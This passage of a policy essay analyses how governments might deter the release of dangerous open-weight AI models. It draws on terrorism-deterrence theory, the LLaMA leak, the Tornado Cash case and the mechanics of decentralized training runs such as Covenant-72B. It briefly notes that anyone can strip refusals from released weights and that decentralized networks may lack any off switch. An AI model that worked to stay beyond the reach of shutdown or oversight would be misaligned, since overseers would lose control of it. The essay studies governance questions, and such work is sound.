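In June 2019 an anonymous programmer began selling DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. He withdrew it the day after a news report caused an outcry, saying that people were too likely to misuse it, but copies kept circulating. The following year the research firm Sensity found a Telegram bot, apparently based on the same software, that people had used to make fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.

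To limit the problem, Stability AI, which publishes open image generators, filtered sexual images much more strictly from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Many users complained that the new model was worse at drawing people, and some kept using the old one. Stability relaxed the filter in the next version a few weeks later. Users could put pressure on Stability because it wanted them to adopt its latest model, whereas they had no way to bring DeepNude's seller back.

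Civitai, a site where people share add-ons for image generators, is the clearest example of activity moving elsewhere. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, most of them women. Civitai hosted most of these models, and many were intended for making sexual images. Civitai banned content depicting real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face.

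The ban may still have achieved something. Someone looking for a model of a classmate might give up if it's no longer on the best-known site, and 5,000 is far fewer than 35,000. But nobody knows how many of the others survive in private collections, so the difference between those numbers doesn't measure how much abuse the ban prevented.

Condemnation works more completely on a service that a company runs itself. The use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs caused an international outcry in January 2026. xAI then restricted the feature for everyone who used its servers.

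The European Union has since turned this disapproval into law. An amendment to its AI rules, which entered into force in July 2026, bans AI-generated intimate images made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The ban will give companies that sell undressing apps to Europeans a strong reason to stop, but it may do little about someone who already has the software at home and uses it in secret. To find out whether the ban works, researchers would have to check whether the number of victims falls as well as the number of apps, since just as many people could be using the tools that remain.

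### When condemnation backfires

Harsh words, like the indiscriminate force that Trager and Zagorcheva warn against, could give open developers a common cause. An engineer might gladly withhold a model that could help someone make a virus. But if officials call all open developers reckless, he may start defending people he used to argue with, including those who want no limits at all.

A protest letter like Jensen Huang's is not enough to show that this has happened, because the companies that signed it may have opposed restrictions all along. Comparing what the same developers did before and after they were criticized would give better evidence. It might show that some had withdrawn their support for limits on virology models, stopped sharing test results with government institutes, or helped to distribute models they had previously refused to host.

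A comparison group would also help. If hobbyists in a country whose officials condemned open models moved to anonymous file-sharing networks, while similar hobbyists elsewhere stayed on Hugging Face, the cause could be resentment or fear of prosecution. The best test would therefore be a case in which officials criticized developers without threatening them. No study appears to have made such a comparison.

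The GPT-4chan case suggests that narrow criticism is less likely to backfire. Signatories of the Stanford statement could condemn the bots without giving up anything they valued about open research, and Kilcher's admirers didn't have to choose between him and the field.

### Is the comparison itself unfair?

An open developer might reasonably object to appearing in the same discussion as al-Qaida. "Terrorist" is among the most damaging things to call a person, and readers may remember the word long after forgetting that the comparison was only about structure. A bank or a university could decide that dealing with open developers isn't worth the trouble. The comparison can also make it seem settled that releasing a model is a kind of attack, when many people think it does more good than harm.

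The choice of terrorism as a starting point needs its own justification, even though scholars often use theories outside their original fields and doing so can show where the theories fail. Biologists are a more flattering comparison for AI developers, and perhaps a more useful one. In 1974 leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. They acted as responsible members of a respected profession, without anyone first having to make genetics disreputable.

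The objection applies most strongly to officials who might make the comparison in public. Delegitimization depends on the audience trusting the critics, and a minister who compared the Allen Institute to a terrorist cell would probably lose the trust of the researchers he needed to persuade.

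## What is left to deter once a model has been released?

People who downloaded GPT-4chan before Hugging Face blocked it can still run their copies, whatever researchers think of the model. Terrorist attacks don't persist in this way, because people have to plan and carry out each one.

A terrorist attack can take years to plan. Trager and Zagorcheva write that Mohammed Atta began recruiting for the September 11 attacks in Hamburg as early as 1996. Over the next five years, he and his associates arranged money, visas, housing and flight lessons, and chose their targets. Anyone who wanted to repeat the attacks would have had to do most of this again, so a state could have disrupted a second attempt by deterring a financier or a pilot. Once a model's weights are released, nobody has to repeat the work of making them. Someone who downloads them today can run them in ten years, even if the developer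 has retired, gone to prison or come to regret publishing them.

### What a threat can still do

A government can still punish the developer of a model already in circulation. This won't remove the model, so the punishment mainly serves to warn other developers. Trager and Zagorcheva think such warnings can justify a lot of effort. A state that wants to deter others has a reason to pursue a culprit even if removing him alone might not be worth the effort.

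But the warning has to come before the release. The US Constitution forbids punishing people under a criminal law passed after they acted. If officials discover that a lawfully published model is dangerous, a new ban can deter only later releases.

The government could also pursue the copies, perhaps by making it a crime to possess them. Websites often recognize a banned file by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. But the hash changes if someone alters even one weight, so a compressed or retrained copy won't match the original. Pressuring the sites that host models is easier, but they can remove only their own copies.

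Compellence would mean threatening the developer until the model is gone. When American aircraft struck Libya in 1986, Qaddafi had the power to stop sponsoring attacks. A developer can delete a model from its own page but not from other people's computers. Under the earlier rule, a threat works only if (*q* − *r*)*C* > *pB*, where *q* is the chance of punishment for defying the state and *r* is the chance of punishment despite complying. If the state will relent only when every copy has disappeared, the developer is equally likely to be punished whether or not it cooperates, so *r* equals *q* and the left side is zero however large the fine.

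A developer that can't change the outcome of a model's release is no longer a coercible target for that model, even if it is easy to find and has plenty to lose. The government can still demand things the developer can do, such as taking down the official copy, warning users about a flaw, or withholding the next version.

### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

Meta's experience in 2023 shows how little a developer may be able to do even when it wants to limit access to a model. Meta announced its first Llama models on February 24, and about a week later a download link leaked on 4chan. The link led to BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server for Meta to have shut down.

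Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the weights or helped people download them. The code-sharing site GitHub took down a download tool by Shawn Presser. The programmer Georgi Gerganov published software that could run the smallest LLaMA model on a laptop. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to criticize how Meta had handled the release. Meta could still tighten its rules for future models, but it could not recall LLaMA. In July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a license that allowed most commercial use.

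If the US government had threatened Meta to make it withdraw LLaMA, it would have been demanding something Meta had already tried to do in part. The episode is an imperfect test, because Meta seems to have focused on websites rather than people who had downloaded the files, and it soon decided it wanted wide distribution. LLaMA was also weak by today's standards, so the leak doesn't show how hard a government would search for copies of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

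### Sanctions on code that nobody controls

The closest legal test of what a government can do about software its developers can't control involves Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer. Cryptocurrency payments appear on a blockchain, a public ledger that a network of computers maintains, so anyone who connects an account to a person can look up that person's other payments. A mixer makes those payments harder to trace.

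Judge Don Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. TREA*, explains how Tornado Cash works. A user deposits, for example, 100 Ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) into a shared pool and receives a secret key. The user can later use the key to withdraw 100 Ether to a different account. If enough people use the pool, an observer can't tell which deposit matches which withdrawal. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, handle the process automatically.

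Developers including Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put Tornado Cash on Ethereum in 2019. They could update the pool contracts at first, but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. At least 20 contracts became immutable, so nobody can change, remove or regain control of them.

In August 2022 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the Tornado Cash website, 37 of its smart contracts and a donation address on its sanctions list, then replaced the listing with a broader one that November. OFAC had concluded that the mixer was helping criminals launder money, including more than $455 million stolen by the North Korean hacking group Lazarus, according to The Star's *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). The sanctions barred Americans from using the code to mix their money but still let them study it.

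Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One had used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace the gift to him. A district court ruled for the Treasury, but the users won on appeal in November 2024.

The main sanctions law, from 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett and two other judges on the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that property has to be something a person can own. They reasoned that nobody could own the immutable contracts because nobody could control them or exclude others from using them. They also noted that the sanctions didn't stop North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money. The judges treated contracts that the developers could still change differently, because the developers could disconnect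 those if they chose to comply. Willett acknowledged that the Treasury's concerns were legitimate and suggested that Congress might update the law.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. It cited "novel legal and policy issues" raised by such sanctions, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. OFAC (2025) kept one individual's property blocked, and Blockhead's *Treasury Department Lifts Sanctions on Tornado Cash, Reaffirms Commitment to Cybersecurity* (2025) identifies him as Semenov.

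### The case against Roman Storm

Prosecutors in New York had charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Two years later, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury couldn't agree on two other charges, conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, while each of the other charges carries up to 20.

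Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to throw out his conviction for legally insufficient evidence. His lawyers argued that his work on the mixer was lawful and that the mixer never took custody of users' money, while prosecutors said he had profited from money laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. Prosecutors also asked to retry him in October 2026 on the charges that had divided the jury. In late August 2026, with Storm's motion still pending, Failla postponed the retrial until April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

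### Punishing people without stopping the code

A state can punish developers for software they no longer control, if it can catch them. Dutch authorities arrested Tornado Cash founder Pertsev in 2022, and a Dutch court sentenced him to more than five years in prison in 2024, though he appealed. The judges held the founders responsible for how Tornado Cash worked, even though the software ran without them. Semenov, another founder and a Russian national, has not faced trial in the United States.

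Prosecutors may find it harder to punish someone who publishes software and then leaves it alone. In the sanctions charge against Storm, they claimed that he kept operating Tornado Cash after the Treasury had sanctioned it, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. He and his colleagues had given up control of the pools, but other parts of the project could still change. If a developer uploads a model and has nothing more to do with it, prosecutors have no similar conduct to charge and would have to argue that the upload itself was a crime.

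The contracts, by contrast, kept running through the sanctions, the arrests and the trial. The sanctions may still have made Tornado Cash less useful, because a mixer hides each user among the others. If only one person has put 100 Ether into a pool, it is obvious who is taking it out. Deposits fell after the 2022 sanctions, so the remaining users had fewer people to hide among. An AI model doesn't have this weakness, because it works as well for one user as for a million.

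The Fifth Circuit's reasoning also may not protect model weights. An immutable contract sits on a shared network that nobody controls, but each copy of a weights file is on a computer that belongs to someone. A government could therefore argue that each copy is property, but it would then have to find thousands of owners.

### One release can be enough

Because a released model stays available, the standard for successful deterrence also changes. Suppose 50 terrorist groups would each carry out one attack without deterrence, and a state's threats make each one 95% likely to refrain. The expected number of attacks falls from 50 to 2.5, which most security services would consider a major success.

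Now suppose that 50 developers could each release a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each independently refrains with probability 0.95. The chance that all of them refrain is 0.95 multiplied by itself 50 times. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or about 92%.

Even if 95% of developers hold back, a single release by one of the others lets anyone have the model. Whether that happens depends heavily on how many developers are able to release it.

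| Developers able to release | Each refrains with probability 0.95 | Each refrains with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% chance of a release | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |

A threat can influence many developers and still do little to reduce the chance that at least one of them goes ahead with a release. If it raised the probability of refraining for each of the 50 developers from 0.8 to 0.95, the expected number of releases would fall from 10 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one release would only fall from almost 100% to 92%. To get that chance down to 10%, the government would need each developer to refrain with a probability of about 0.998.

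The comparison makes deterrence look somewhat more effective against terrorism than it is, because a single attack can also be catastrophic. When Trager and Zagorcheva wrote, many scholars feared that terrorists would obtain nuclear weapons, and a state facing 50 groups with nuclear bombs would not be safe if it stopped 95% of them. Later releases can also do harm, since a second model might be easier to use or run on cheaper hardware.

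The calculation also assumes that the developers decide independently, which they probably don't. They read the same news, follow some of the same laws and watch what happens to one another. Suppose each refrains with probability 0.99 in a year with a recent AI accident and 0.91 in a year without one. If both kinds of year are equally likely, the average is still 0.95, but the chance of at least one release in a given year falls from 92% to about 69%. In the extreme case, where all 50 always make the same choice, the chance is 5%. A government therefore gains more from a rule or shared norm that leads developers to hold back together than from separate threats of the same average strength.

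Developers can also influence one another in the opposite direction, because one company's restraint can make a rival's release more profitable. If most firms withhold their best models, the one that doesn't may attract all the customers who want an open model. The risk can therefore be higher than calculated.

### When every developer means well

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a 2016 paper by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes a group whose members all want to do good and can each act alone. Each member estimates whether an action would do more good than harm, and some get it wrong. If they all act on their own judgment, one overly optimistic member is enough for the action to go ahead, even if nobody is reckless. This is the unilateralist's curse, and larger groups are more prone to it because they are more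 likely to include someone who makes that mistake.

Suppose a model would do more harm than good, and developers' estimates of its value form a bell curve centered on the true value. If the true value is 1.64 standard deviations below zero (a standard deviation measures how widely the estimates scatter), each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it should release the model. With 50 developers, there is again a 92% chance that at least one makes this mistake.

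Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should compare their reasons before acting, or give up some of their freedom to act alone, for instance by accepting a majority decision. A developer that notices 49 others holding back the same kind of model should ask whether they know something it doesn't. But competing companies may not want to reveal what they can build, and competition law might restrict what they can agree to.

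The curse also gives governments a reason to use modest threats, even against well-intentioned developers. Suppose the expected penalty makes each developer hold back unless its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Each then has only about a 0.4% chance of releasing the harmful model, and the chance that at least one of the 50 releases it falls to about 19%. The penalty would also stop some good releases, as it did for the salaried researcher. It would have far less effect on someone who wanted to do harm or whose estimate was wildly wrong.

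### How easily can someone else take their place?

Trager and Zagorcheva note that deterring particular individuals weakens a terrorist group only if willing replacements are scarce. They think replacements are often only somewhat scarce, so they focus on classes of people whom a group can't do without. If a state deters one driver, the group can find another, but it may have more trouble if wealthy donors in general become afraid to give.

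Among open developers, people who can remove a model's refusals are easy to replace. A government that deterred half of them might not reduce the number of dangerous models in circulation, because the other half could modify the same weights. Companies that can train a model near the frontier are much harder to replace. If only three companies can build a model with some dangerous ability, and all three are nervous about releasing it, deterring them can substantially lower the chance that such a model is released.

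That advantage may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the algorithms behind language models double in efficiency every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At 8.4 months per doubling, a developer would need only a tenth of the computing power after about 28 months. Kembery also cites a projection that the cost of training a model of given ability could fall to about 0.1% of the original within five years. Training a model as capable as the leading ones of 2024 would then cost no more than a family car by 2029. He cautions that progress could plateau.

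If the projection is roughly right, a government that has to deter three companies this year may have to deter 50 developers a few years later. Even if the original three held back, another developer would release a comparable model.

### How long does a released model stay dangerous?

A released model can't be recalled, but it may matter less as it ages. Few people still want to use the first LLaMA, and an attacker would usually prefer something newer. An old model may also become less useful for hacking as defenders use better models to find and fix the flaws it could exploit.

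But a released model can remain dangerous after better ones appear. If a model could guide a non-expert through making a pathogen in 2026, it could still do so in 2030. It would become less dangerous only if something else had changed, for example if a vaccine had become available or companies that sell DNA had introduced stricter checks.

Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights does not by itself spread its abilities on a large scale, because running a model at scale still takes specialized chips, usually in large data centers, that most people cannot afford. Governments can therefore still intervene through the companies that provide computing power. Such intervention would hinder an attacker who wants thousands of copies of a large model to search for software flaws at once more than one who needs a single copy for a few weeks of advice. Kembery also expects smaller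 models, which run on cheaper hardware, to become more capable.

Deterrence can be worthwhile even if it only postpones a release. Suppose each capable developer independently has a 5% chance per year of releasing a certain model. With 50 developers, the first release usually comes within a year. With three, it takes about seven years on average, though in practice the number of developers would probably grow. Seven years might be long enough to develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's oldest computers. If defenders don't use the time, the delay prevents only the harm the model would have caused during those years.

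### Before the upload

A state has the most influence while the weights are still on a few computers that the developer controls. At that stage the developer can delete the model, delay its release, or offer it only through its own servers.

Trager and Zagorcheva's advice to threaten the early steps of a plot, while success is still uncertain, also applies to a company deciding whether to train a model. In an invented example, training costs the company 20 and has a 0.3 chance of producing a model worth 100 to release. The expected punishment for releasing it is 40, so a successful release would be worth only 60. Before training, the company's expected gain is 0.3 × 60, or 18, which is less than the cost of training, so it doesn't start. If it had already trained a successful model, the 20 would already be spent, and the company would release the model to gain 60.

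However, the government may not want to stop the training. If the company could earn 70 by selling access to the successful model through its own servers, training would be worthwhile again, and the same penalty would deter the company from releasing the weights. Deterrence works better here because the company has an attractive alternative to release.

Officials may easily notice a large training run, but nobody can be sure yet which abilities the model will have, so a government that threatens every large project will discourage many harmless ones. After training but before the upload, the developer can test the model for dangerous abilities and still decide not to publish it. By then, though, it has already spent the money for training, so the government may need a stronger threat or a better offer.

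Officials also have to know that a model exists. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold. This could alert officials before a release, but the rule doesn't require developers to wait for their approval.

A leak can make a model's weights public before its developer has decided to publish them, as happened with LLaMA. If a company shares weights with 1,000 approved researchers and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Careful vetting helps, but sharing the weights with fewer researchers may help more.

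Hobbyists leave governments much less time to act. A hobbyist can retrain a small published model in an afternoon and upload the result that evening, before any official has heard of it.

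## Who can be coerced when no one runs the training?

The best time to threaten a developer is before it uploads the model's weights, when nobody else has them. With decentralized training, a government may never get that chance. In the largest run of this kind so far, every contributor had a complete copy of the unfinished model, so any of them could have published it without asking the organizers. To prevent a release, a government would have to threaten other people or companies, and which ones would depend on how the training works.

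### How strangers train a model together

To train a language model, a computer gives it text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this step many thousands of times. Companies usually spread the work across many chips in a data center, and the chips combine their results after every step. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B this way on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Ordinary internet connections are much too slow for this method. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a single exchange of results over a home connection would take tens of minutes, whereas a data center finishes a whole step in under a second.

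Decentralized projects therefore have contributors train separately for a while before they combine their results. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, explain how they did this for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and each round had four steps:

1. All contributors start with identical copies of the model.
2. Each trains its copy on its own share of the text for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
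3. Each calculates how much its weights have changed and uploads a compressed version of the changes.
4. Each downloads the best contributors' changes, averages them, and applies the average to the model from the start of the round. All the copies then match again.

For a single weight,

new value = old value − *a* × (average change),

where each contributor's change is the old value minus the value it reached on its own, and *a* is a number that the organizers choose. Suppose a weight starts the round at 2.0 and three contributors reach 1.7, 1.8 and 1.9. Their changes are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which average 0.2. With *a* set to 1, as it was for most of the run, everyone starts the next round at 1.8.

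Contributors save bandwidth by sending only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change takes 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so the 64 take 896 bits in total. Sending all 4,096 at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. A contributor keeps most of what it didn't send and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually sent. Combining the results took about 70 seconds per round, which left the chips training nearly 95% of the time.

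Since anyone with the hardware could join, some contributors might have cheated. A program called Gauntlet tested whether each contributor's changes made the model better at predicting small samples of text. If the changes helped more with random text than with the contributor's own share, the contributor might have copied someone else's work and got a negative score. Gauntlet selected at most 20 contributors per round and ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in its own cryptocurrency, TAO.

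The startup Pluralis Research instead split its Pluralis-8B model into seven stages and gave each contributor's computer only one, as Avraham and colleagues describe. Other programs passed each piece of text through the stages in turn. Someone with a gaming graphics card can therefore help train a model too big for the card to hold. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights. But Pluralis's own computers regularly saved copies of the stages to cloud storage, so the company could presumably have put them together.

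*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each part of a model its own training goal, so a contributor can train one part without waiting for the rest. Toth and Oprisa have tried it only in small experiments, and a coordinator still combined the results in their shared training run.

### How big are these runs?

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience accepted only contributors the organizers had approved. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were permissionless, meaning people could join without approval. The table compares these four decentralized runs with Llama 3.1 405B. The computing figures for the decentralized runs come from the earlier rule of thumb, six times parameters times tokens.

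| Model | Published | Parameters | Training tokens | Computing power (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

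Meta used about 80 times as much computing power to train Llama 3.1 405B as the contributors used for Covenant-72B. They would have needed about 20 times as much as they used to reach the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its frontier model Grok 4 in 2025, roughly 1,000 times as much as was used for Covenant-72B. Companies rarely publish these figures, and they may have used more for some newer models.

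Decentralized runs and frontier runs are both growing quickly. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1 did about 16 months earlier, a doubling roughly every five months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) puts the doubling time for frontier models at about six months. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but at those rates decentralized runs would take many years to catch up.

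Covenant-72B performs roughly like a good open model from 2023. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% and Consilience 24.2%, while guessing among the four answers would score about 25%. Lidin and colleagues, who ran all of these tests themselves, caution that the models differ in training data and methods, so the scores don't isolate the effect of decentralization.

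After INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect moved away from training whole models over the internet. For INTELLECT-2, contributors further trained an existing model. Kryś and colleagues mention later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than that original model, though they couldn't tell whether decentralized training was the reason. Prime Intellect then made INTELLECT-3, released in November 2025, by further training a Z.ai model on 512 chips in a single cluster. The company was founded to decentralize training, but it apparently found a cluster more practical when it wanted a stronger model.

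Other projects are trying to make participation cheaper. Contributors trained Pluralis-8B, a small model, over 40 days on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, at 63% of a data center's efficiency. In September 2026 Chutes, a team on the Bittensor network, announced that it had trained an 8-billion-parameter model on consumer cards for $6,500, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026), a press release for the conference where Chutes made the announcement. The release includes no test results.

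### Al-Qaida's roles and their counterparts

Davis and Jenkins divided al-Qaida's system into roles, including leaders, financiers, logisticians, recruiters, foot soldiers and supporters. The table below lists possible, loose counterparts in decentralized training. Most of the people in the right-hand column are doing nothing unlawful.

| Role in al-Qaida | Closest counterpart | Can a state find them? | What do they value? | Can others replace them? |
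|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Protocol authors and organizers | Yes, in the main runs so far | Their company, reputation and project | Not easily during a run |
| Financiers | Investors and token holders | Large ones, usually | Returns and the token's price | Partly |
| Foot soldiers | Contributors of computing power | Some of them | Payments, interest in the project | Easily |
| Logisticians | Chip and cloud suppliers | Yes | Sales and export licenses | Cloud companies more easily than chipmakers |
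| Logisticians | Model hosts | Yes | Users and business customers | Yes, with some inconvenience |
| Supporters | Users | Businesses, usually | A cheap or private service | Training can go on without them |

Decentralized training lacks recruiters to coerce because software does much of the recruiting. Lidin and colleagues set Covenant-72B's rewards so that new contributors had a reason to join when others left. Threats have no effect on a payment rule, but a government can try to make the payments worth less.

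### The organizers still matter

Both permissionless runs depended on people whom a state could find. Covenant-72B's organizers made decisions throughout training. When fewer contributors took part than planned, the organizers changed the schedule so training could last longer. When progress slowed near the end, they lowered *a* from 1 to 0.65. Without those decisions, the contributors might have finished with a worse model or stopped early.

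Pluralis kept more control. It ran a program that admitted contributors and assigned each a stage of the model to train. Only Pluralis's own computers averaged the results, because a contributor who left mid-round could have disrupted the round. Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized", although they hope to build a system that needs no central coordination.

Even a network advertised as independent may have someone in charge. Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, later left Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network of "decentralization theater". He claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had far more control than the network's public image suggested. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, a German news article, Covenant also complained about the suspension of token payments to its projects and visible sales of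 tokens during the dispute. BTC-ECHO stressed that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. If they are true, someone at Bittensor could already punish a project for leaving, and a government could press that person to use the same power on its behalf.

Bittensor's developers also appear in public. More than 70 of its teams took part in the Montreal conference where Chutes announced its model, and several founders attended in person.

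### What would a falling token price do?

Investors in decentralized AI may be easier to threaten than its most committed developers. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026) reports that Yuma, a subsidiary of the American investment company DCG, had staked more than $200 million on Bittensor. Staking means locking up tokens to support a network, usually in return for more tokens. The figure comes from Yuma's own announcement, which also shows that the company is not trying to stay hidden.

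A government could hurt investors without finding any of them if it made the token less attractive to own. BTC-ECHO reports that TAO, Bittensor's token, fell by about 18% when Covenant left the network. A domestic ban on trading the token might cause a bigger fall, and contributors would then earn less for the same work.

An invented example shows why a fall in the price of a network's token might shrink a training run without ending it. The network pays out tokens worth $16,000 a day, shared equally among 20 contributors. Each receives $800 and spends $700 running its machines. If the token's price falls by 18%, the daily payment is worth $13,120, or $656 each, so all of them lose money. But if two contributors leave, the other 18 receive about $729 each, which covers their costs. Even a 75% fall would leave enough to cover the costs of five contributors.

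Some contributors would keep going at a loss because they believed in the project or expected the price to recover. Others might leave early if they feared prosecution. But a training run with five contributors would take much longer, and its organizers might give up before it finished.

### Why contributors are hard to deter as a group

A single contributor should be fairly easy to deter. He usually earns modest payments and knows that the run will probably finish without him, so he has little reason to risk a fine. But the organizers also know that contributors are easy to deter, and have designed their systems to cope when people leave.

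The network training Pluralis-8B had 607 departures in 40 days, about 15 a day, and training continued. In tests on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that results suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the computers took part in averaging, and recovered once the network dropped the failing computers. A threat that scared off one contributor in ten might therefore only slow the run. Toth and Oprisa found in a simulation that a model could still learn when only 42% of updates arrived in time, though it did noticeably worse.

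Covenant-72B had fewer contributors to lose than Pluralis-8B. At least 70 took part in total, but on average only about 24 were active at once, and Gauntlet used the work of about 17. Few hobbyists own eight B200 chips, so many of the contributors were probably companies or people renting chips from them. Deterring twenty contributors of this size would have seriously set back the run, while Pluralis-8B could have lost twenty owners of gaming cards with little effect.

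### Suppliers and hosts as pressure points

Companies that supply AI developers have even more to lose than al-Qaida's wealthy financiers did, and they don't need to care about any particular customer.

Ansari considers computing power easier to govern than data or algorithms because large training runs need physical equipment, a few companies make the advanced chips, and officials can measure how much computing a run uses. Cloud companies already keep billing records of what hardware customers rent and for how long, and Ansari thinks governments could soon require them to check customers' identities as well. A 2023 American executive order included such checks for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

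These records don't cover people who own their chips. Engineers have proposed chips that count their own calculations and stop at a limit, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be used widely enough. Like a published model, a chip already sold keeps working after its maker changes its policy. Pressure on chipmakers would therefore affect future training runs more than current ones.

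Covenant-72B also relied on the internet company Cloudflare. Contributors uploaded their changes to Cloudflare storage, and everyone else downloaded them from there. If a court had ordered Cloudflare to close those accounts, training would have stopped at least until the organizers moved to another service. Cloudflare would have had little reason to resist, because one AI project can't have been worth much to it.

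That indifference makes intermediaries easy to over-deter. For example, a storage company might make $1,000 a year from an AI project and see a 1% chance that serving it will lead to a $1 million fine. The expected fine is $10,000, so the company would close the account even if the project were 99% likely to be harmless. A state that threatens intermediaries should therefore tell them exactly which customers it means, or they may refuse anyone who looks risky.

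Model hosts are in a similar position, but Nvidia, one of the biggest chip suppliers, is buying the best-known one, Hugging Face. Nvidia confirmed the $12.93 billion deal in September 2026 and promised to leave Hugging Face open, The Next Web reported. Competition authorities would normally have to approve a deal of this size before it closed, and they can attach conditions. If the deal goes through, a single American company will make the chips that many open developers train on and run the site where they publish the results.

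The purchase could make pressure on Hugging Face more effective, because Nvidia needs export licenses and government goodwill for its much larger chip business. But Nvidia also has a commercial interest in open models and can afford better lobbyists than Hugging Face could, which could make the pressure harder to apply. If Hugging Face became much stricter, developers could publish elsewhere, as some of Civitai's users did when that site banned models of real people.

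### A run that outlives its founders

In the hardest case for deterrence, nobody would be in charge. After publishing the software, the founders could leave or go to prison and the training run would continue. New contributors would join without anyone's permission, and their computers would check one another's work, combine the results and pay out rewards. No single person could change the rules or stop the run.

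In a true peer-to-peer training network, participants' computers would deal directly with one another. The network would not need a central server to pass updates through, or an organization to assign the work and monitor the machines. Most networks that Kryś and colleagues examined had at least one of the two. Nobody had built a true peer-to-peer training network by mid-2025, and Pluralis still hadn't in July 2026.

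Kryś and colleagues worry that a decentralized AI network might have no off switch. Some researchers want governments to be able to shut down an AI system that is out of control or being misused. A government can usually try to cut off the data center, even when the model's weights are public. If thousands of people train or run the model together on their own machines, there may be no obvious place to intervene and nobody to hold accountable. Kryś and colleagues say that developers of decentralized AI recognize the problem but have no clear solution. The researchers also expect decentralized training to be harder for governments to detect.

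A network can keep running after its founder leaves. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, stopped communicating with other developers in 2011, but people around the world still run its software. Those known as miners earn new coins by using computers that compete to add payments to the blockchain. In 2021, when close to half of the world's mining took place in China, the Chinese government cracked down on it. The government coerced many individual miners, but Bitcoin kept working. The network's computing power fell by about half within weeks, then recovered by the end of the year as miners moved abroad and others expanded.

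A crackdown like this would probably do more damage to an AI training run. Bitcoin automatically makes mining easier when miners leave, but a model needs roughly the same total computing however few people are left. If a six-month run lost half its computing power after three months, the remaining work would take six more months instead of three. A better model might be published before then, and contributors might see little point in finishing.

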